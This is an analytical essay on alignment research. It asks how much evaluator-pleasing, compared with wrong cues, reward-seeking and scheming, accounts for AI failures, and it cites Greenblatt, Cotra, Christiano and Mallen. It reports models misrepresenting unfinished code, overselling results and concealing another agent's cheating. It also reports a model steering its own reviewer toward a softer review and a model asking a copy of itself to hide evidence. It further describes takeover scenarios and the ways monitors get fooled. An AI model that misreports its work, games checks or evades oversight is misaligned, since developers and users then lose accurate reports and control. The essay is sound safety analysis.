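*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar concern about using AI agents for alignment research. Even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, the results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a method that had failed. According to the paper, this is likely to happen mainly in research tasks that have no clear standard of success and are hard to supervise.

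Chen and colleagues avoided that difficulty by choosing failures that public tests already measured. They contrast these with scalable oversight and with getting a model to report knowledge its evaluators lack, which have no ready-made test of success. Their agents could tell whether a method had made Qwen3.5-2B less sycophantic because the tests included a way to score its answers. For the questions Christiano worried about, developers would first have to find an evaluator they could trust to score the answers.

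## How much of the long-run problem this habit accounts for

None of these training methods stops models from telling evaluators what they want to hear on questions that nobody can check, so some of the habit will probably survive for a long time. How large a share of long-run failures it accounts for also depends on whether other failures shrink as models and datasets grow (the fourth premise), and on what people mean by "share".

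### Three meanings of "share"

The simplest measure of this habit's contribution is the share of observed failures it causes. A researcher could collect a thousand bad answers from ordinary use, work out what caused each one, and count those that came from pleasing the evaluator. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Existing figures can't replace it because they have different denominators and describe symptoms whose causes remain uncertain. Anthropic's 9% is the proportion of personal-guidance conversations in which Claude was sycophantic, while METR's results concern cheating on its own tests.

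A count of recorded failures would tend to miss those that come from telling evaluators what they want to hear, because an evaluator who is pleased with an answer approves it and records no failure. Evaluators can catch an invented date by looking it up, but they may never notice the flaws in a persuasive strategy memo.

This view concerns the habit's share of the failures that will remain once larger models and better data have removed the ones they can. Researchers can't observe that share yet, so they can only extrapolate from which failures are shrinking and how fast.

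People who worry about catastrophes care more about the share of severe harm, which can be very different from the share of failures. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 failures remain. In 99 of them, a model pleases its evaluator and does 1 unit of harm. In the other, a scheming model sabotages something important and does 1,000 units. Evaluator-pleasing then accounts for 99% of the failures but only 9% of the harm. Experiments provide little evidence about the share of harm, because the worst outcomes involve systems more capable than any that researchers have studied.

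### Four other explanations

Other kinds of failure could also persist as models grow. For each of the main ones, the table gives a test on which a model with that failure should behave differently from a model that tells evaluators what they want to hear.

| Explanation | What the model does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cue | Follows some feature that went with high scores in training, such as short answers | Make it obvious that the evaluator now dislikes the feature. The model follows it anyway. |
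| Emergent misalignment | Misbehaves broadly after training on a narrow fault | Show the behaviour to the evaluator, who marks it down. |
| Reward-seeking | Pursues the score itself | Offer a way to change the recorded score without winning the evaluator's approval. The model takes it. |
| Scheming | Behaves well in training to protect a long-term goal | Offer a safe chance to advance that goal once approval no longer matters. The model takes it. |

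These tests are hard to run in practice because a schemer will behave well if it suspects it is being tested, and a model may follow several of these patterns at once.

The fourth premise is best supported where models learn the wrong cue. Moving the coin in a small fraction of CoinRun's levels was enough to make agents go for it far more often. The evidence from language models is less encouraging. Clymer and colleagues' larger models were no better on average at avoiding bad habits, and the habit of choosing shorter answers persisted despite a good deal of contrary data. The fourth premise is also open to a doubt Christiano raised in his 2021 post on testing whether honesty generalises. He said he would be fairly sceptical of anyone who admitted that current models generalise poorly from a few categories but expected future ones to do well just because they are smarter.

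Wrong cues can also survive varied data if the scores are unreliable. For example, a model may learn that reports with long lists of completed steps get high scores. If raters can't tell whether the steps were useful, they will keep rewarding the lists. Wrong cues and evaluator-pleasing should therefore both decline when evaluators are reliable, and both can persist when they aren't. In either case, the share of failures that comes from evaluator-pleasing need not rise.

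Emergent misalignment looks easier to reduce because evaluators dislike its results when they see them. It also seems to start with training that rewards cheating, so better scoring should prevent some of it. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary safety training can fix a model's behaviour in conversation while the model continues to misbehave when using tools. Larger models and datasets don't obviously help with that.

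Reward-seeking has much the same origin as evaluator-pleasing. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward on its current attempt at a task, called an episode. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), he adds models that want training to reinforce each action, and models that want developers to deploy them, whatever reward they get. He calls the whole family fitness-seekers. Counting fitness-seekers together with evaluator-pleasing models gives a larger share than counting them separately.

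Scheming is the hardest case for the fourth premise. It requires planning and an understanding of how training works. Larger models should be better at both, so scheming could become more common as other failures decline.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra used an analogy to contrast this habit with scheming. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't read CVs or check references, and has to rely on interviews and work trials. The applicants include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions; and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. All three can pass any test the child is likely to invent.

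The child stands for the people who train a powerful model. A saint is roughly a model with the honest policy, although Cotra considers actions as well as answers. Her sycophant seeks the approval of whoever scores it, so it corresponds to the evaluator-pleasing policy, which includes more than flattering users.

The sycophantic models Ajeya Cotra imagines can do enormous damage. One gives financial advice and gets approval when its customers make money, so it puts them into Ponzi schemes that appear to have excellent returns. Another gets approval for developing vaccines quickly, so it secretly releases germs that it already understands. A model could therefore cause severe harm without a hidden long-term goal, but it would have to take elaborate actions to win approval, which goes far beyond repeating a misconception about nutrition.

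Cotra's schemer starts out with a wrong cue. In her example, a model that designs drugs learns to value understanding chemistry and physics, because better understanding nearly always led to better drugs and more approval. It later works out that people are training it and would change its motives if it openly put its curiosity first, so it acts exactly as a saint would until people can no longer control it. The CoinRun agents were unaware of being trained, so varied levels could correct them. If a more capable model can recognise what the correction is for, its added capability might help it hide a wrong cue rather than unlearn it.

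### Christiano's five options

Christiano expected evaluator-pleasing to appear well before scheming and then lose out to it. He explained why in the comments on his 2021 post, to a reader who wasn't convinced that pleasing people was the simpler habit to learn. He and the reader compared five things that training might produce.

| What the model does | Christiano's view in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Reports its beliefs honestly | Might be easier or harder to learn than predicting the evaluator directly, but eventually loses to every other option |
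| Predicts the evaluator directly, using what it knows about people | Likely to appear early in a simple form |
| Decides to win at training, then works out that this means predicting the evaluator | Much less likely |
| Decides to do whatever is useful for almost any goal, then works out that this means winning at training | Much less likely |
| Pursues a long-term goal, and reasons from there to all the steps above | Very unlikely at the time, but eventually overtakes the other ways of pleasing the evaluator |

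Every option except honesty requires the model to predict what the evaluator will approve. Predicting this directly takes the least reasoning, which favours that approach in weaker models. Starting from a long-term goal takes more reasoning, but almost any goal will do. A model with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of studying physics would both have reason to please their evaluators during training. Once models can do the extra reasoning easily, this wide choice of goals favours the long-term option.

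The reader suggested the reasoning might already be easy if the training text spelled it out, as a book of instructions for language models would. Christiano disagreed. He thought even the step from wanting to win at training to predicting the evaluator was very hard for models of the time, and said he would change his view a lot if he saw a model do anything even slightly like it.

Models have now done something like the reasoning that Christiano considered too hard for a language model in 2021. During training, o3 wrote more and more about how its tasks were scored, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked. Neither case shows a long-term goal, but the difficulty of this reasoning no longer looks like much of a barrier, so one of Christiano's reasons for expecting scheming to come late is now weaker.

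His reason for expecting it to win eventually is also open to dispute. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on scheming, makes a related counting argument. A schemer can have a very wide range of goals and still score well, while other high-scoring models need fairly specific goals, so there are more possible schemers for training to find. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* includes an attempt to debunk this argument. Counting possible goals seems a poor guide by itself, because training doesn't pick among them at random. If it did, a model would be as likely to end up with an absurd goal as with one that its training text had made familiar.

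Christiano was ready to see evaluator-pleasing as the main reason for pessimism if existing models generalised well, and later results only partly show that they do. Given easy examples, Hase and colleagues' models achieved most of what they could do on hard questions. But Clymer and colleagues' models failed badly on tests for particular habits, mostly without having learned to please anyone. On that evidence, ordinary failures were still too common in 2023 for evaluator-pleasing to be the main worry. Nobody has repeated the comparison across a wide range of current models.

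Christiano's two predictions are compatible if evaluator-pleasing dominates for a while and long-term goals take over later. He also tentatively guessed that the reasons training favours simpler alternatives to honesty might be the core of the problem, and that addressing them might leave no separate difficulty about long-term goals. If so, work on evaluator-pleasing could be worth more than the habit's share of failures suggests.

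### Seeking apparent success

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of this kind of behaviour. In it, Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often oversold their work, left out problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't.

Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that he could interrupt it at various points. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model presented the old functions as a backward-compatibility feature. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it hadn't.

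This admission is useful evidence because the model evidently had the information, whereas with most wrong answers it is hard to tell whether the model knew better. It also counts slightly against the idea that the model was bent on approval, since it gave up the pretence at the first direct question. Perhaps training punishes false answers to direct questions more reliably than omissions, which graders have to notice for themselves.

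Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that much of it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, with no single aim behind them, and that the main cause is poor grading of work that is hard to check. If so, the share of failures due to evaluator-pleasing depends on how broadly the term is defined. A model that has learned to write confident summaries and skip awkward steps may never predict what a particular evaluator will approve. A strict definition would exclude this model, but a broader one would include it because the same grading errors reinforce its habits. Training also wouldn't particularly favour a general drive to please evaluators over a collection of small habits that scores just as well and is no harder to learn.

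His experience isn't representative of ordinary use, because he gave the models very hard tasks and left them to work alone for long periods. Some people also told him that OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, oversold its work less. He thought it about 70% likely that, on tasks equally close to the models' limits, the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% likely that it would be almost gone. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the result. This is close to a forecast that evaluator-pleasing will make up a large share of the remaining failures, but only for work that is hard to check.

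An employee of an AI company replied that the behaviour was real, but that current models don't do worse things such as scheming or working out how to game their training, and that they generally admit their mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought some OpenAI models had tried fairly hard to reason about their graders. OpenAI has since told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct, so the more reassuring part of the reply may already be out of date.

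Other readers disagreed about the cause. One thought Greenblatt had understated the problem, because everything he described would make sense if the models were doing their best to get whatever training rewarded. Another thought much of it fell somewhere between poor motives and poor ability. A model that skips testing may be trying to hide a failure, or may have bad judgement about how to test software, and Greenblatt himself often couldn't tell which. A third pointed out that some work is hard to check today but may be easy to check later. The quality of a business plan is uncertain when it arrives but much clearer after six months of results, and companies could train on those results. Evaluators could then correct models on more kinds of work, though the feedback would be slow.

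### Reasons to expect honesty to generalise

If honesty carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't, telling evaluators what they want to hear will account for a small share of long-term generalisation failures, however the other failures turn out. Cotra lists the view that honesty will carry over among the main beliefs of optimists about alignment. They think "answer every question honestly" is probably the easiest rule for training to find.

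Models can tell evaluators what they want to hear without a prompt that asks for it. Greenblatt never asked for a misleading account of his program, and o3 became more willing to break a promise when it had read that graders would reward the result. These cases weaken one argument that the habit accounts for only a small share of the long-run problem. As the title of *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* suggests, prompts don't easily make current models lie, so dishonesty may not be common by accident either.

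Another optimist emphasises pretraining, which gives a model a rich idea of good behaviour before anyone scores its answers, so later training only has to select that idea. Developers can also use each well-behaved model to check a slightly more capable successor, and can learn from failures. An Anthropic researcher who also considers current models well aligned was less confident about this plan. People can still understand what current models do by reading their output, he argued, and the hard version of the problem begins when they no longer can. He also feared that the gap between each model and its successor would widen, but a third researcher answered that standard measures of capability show a fairly steady gap.

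Honesty might also generalise in some respects and not in others. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra argued that evaluators' errors would steadily favour deceit over a simple policy of being honest and friendly. A critic replied that "honest and friendly" covers many separate habits, such as being polite, not hurting anyone and warning people about a plan that will go wrong in three days. Evaluators' mistakes reward a model for breaking some of these habits but hardly ever for breaking others. Training could then produce a model that would never hurt anyone but still oversells its work, which fits current assistants quite well. If so, evaluator-pleasing could account for a large share of the remaining failures but a small share of severe harm.

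### If the share is large

Flawed work that looks right would become a much bigger problem as people rely on models for research. In one of Greenblatt's projects, several agents tried different ways to improve a numerical result, and he asked another model to combine their work. One agent had plainly cheated, which made its result look much better. The combining model didn't point this out, although it recognised the cheating as soon as he asked. A reader mentioned a similar case in physics. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard wrote a theoretical paper with Claude and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match and smoothed a curve to make it look better.

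Greenblatt expects this habit to hurt safety research more than research that makes models more capable. Teams trying to make a model faster or more capable can usually measure their progress with a benchmark, but there may be no test of whether an argument about a future system is sound. He thinks the difference is modest for now but will grow, because companies have good commercial reasons to fix the failures their customers notice. The difference would matter most if people handed safety research over to AI systems entirely, since they would then depend on those systems for the work they could check least well.

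Adding AI graders helps less if they have the same habit. Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model usually gave a fairly accurate review. But when a model chose its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a softer review. Reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and even then misleading reports sometimes fooled them. As a result, runs that had cheated and accomplished less could look better than honest ones. If developers train the next model on such reviews, it learns to write reports that convince reviewers. A grader can also learn to return the verdict that the people grading it expect.

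Evaluators dislike signs of misconduct, so training removes the signs they can see, whether or not it removes the cause. Cotra imagined a company that catches its model trying to take control of the system that scores it and responds with a large negative reward. This could teach the model not to seek control, or to wait until an attempt is more likely to succeed. In both cases the company sees no more attempts. Developers can produce the same effect without penalising anything by trying several training methods and releasing the model that looks best in their tests. A fall in measured failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety when evaluator-pleasing accounts for many of the remaining failures.

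Cotra also argued that seeking approval or reward could end in an AI takeover. While people have firm control, a model gets the best scores by doing good work and occasionally deceiving them. If the model later runs much of the economy and people no longer understand what it does, it could secure high scores more reliably by seizing control of the scoring and preventing anyone from taking it back. She assumed that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only obvious precautions, and she said that the exact scenario was very unlikely. As she acknowledged to a critic, it also requires the model to generalise well beyond its training. Nothing in training would reward it for seizing control, so it would have to work out for itself, in an unfamiliar situation, that doing so would raise its score.

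### Whether a pleasing model is safer than a scheming one

Many researchers who take evaluator-pleasing seriously still consider scheming much more dangerous. Mallen gives two reasons why fitness-seekers are safer. Satisfying them often takes few resources, so people can do it without losing power. Each also tends to pursue only its own reward, so it may have no reason to help another model deceive its developers. A company could reward one model for exposing another, which wouldn't work on schemers that shared a goal of escaping control.

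Models that tell evaluators what they want to hear have two advantages over schemers. A model that only wants approval for its current answer has no reason to seek long-term power. It will also probably behave after deployment much as it did in training, so developers have some chance of seeing the problem, whereas a schemer has a reason to behave perfectly until misbehaving would serve its goals.

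One researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI systems guesses that scheming accounts for about half of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI. Telling evaluators what they want to hear would be only part of the other half. Greenblatt expects that poor work that looks good will most likely be the main problem when AI first takes over AI research completely. He would worry a great deal about schemers at much higher levels of capability, or sooner if models begin to do most of their reasoning in a form that people can't read.

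Both of Mallen's reassurances are incomplete. He thinks much of the risk comes from models that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise harmless, which people may trust with more than they should. Greenblatt adds that companies are fairly likely to train models on real use, or on tasks based on it, perhaps partly to fix problems such as overselling. Training on long real-world tasks might teach a model to care about approval over longer periods, and the distinction between pleasing an evaluator and pursuing a long-term goal would become less clear.

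Scheming and evaluator-pleasing can also combine. Suppose a company asks its AI assistants to check whether a new model is scheming, and they write a thorough, reassuring report because such reports have always scored well. If the new model's scheming then causes a disaster, any division of the harm between the two failures would be arbitrary, because preventing either one might have prevented the disaster.
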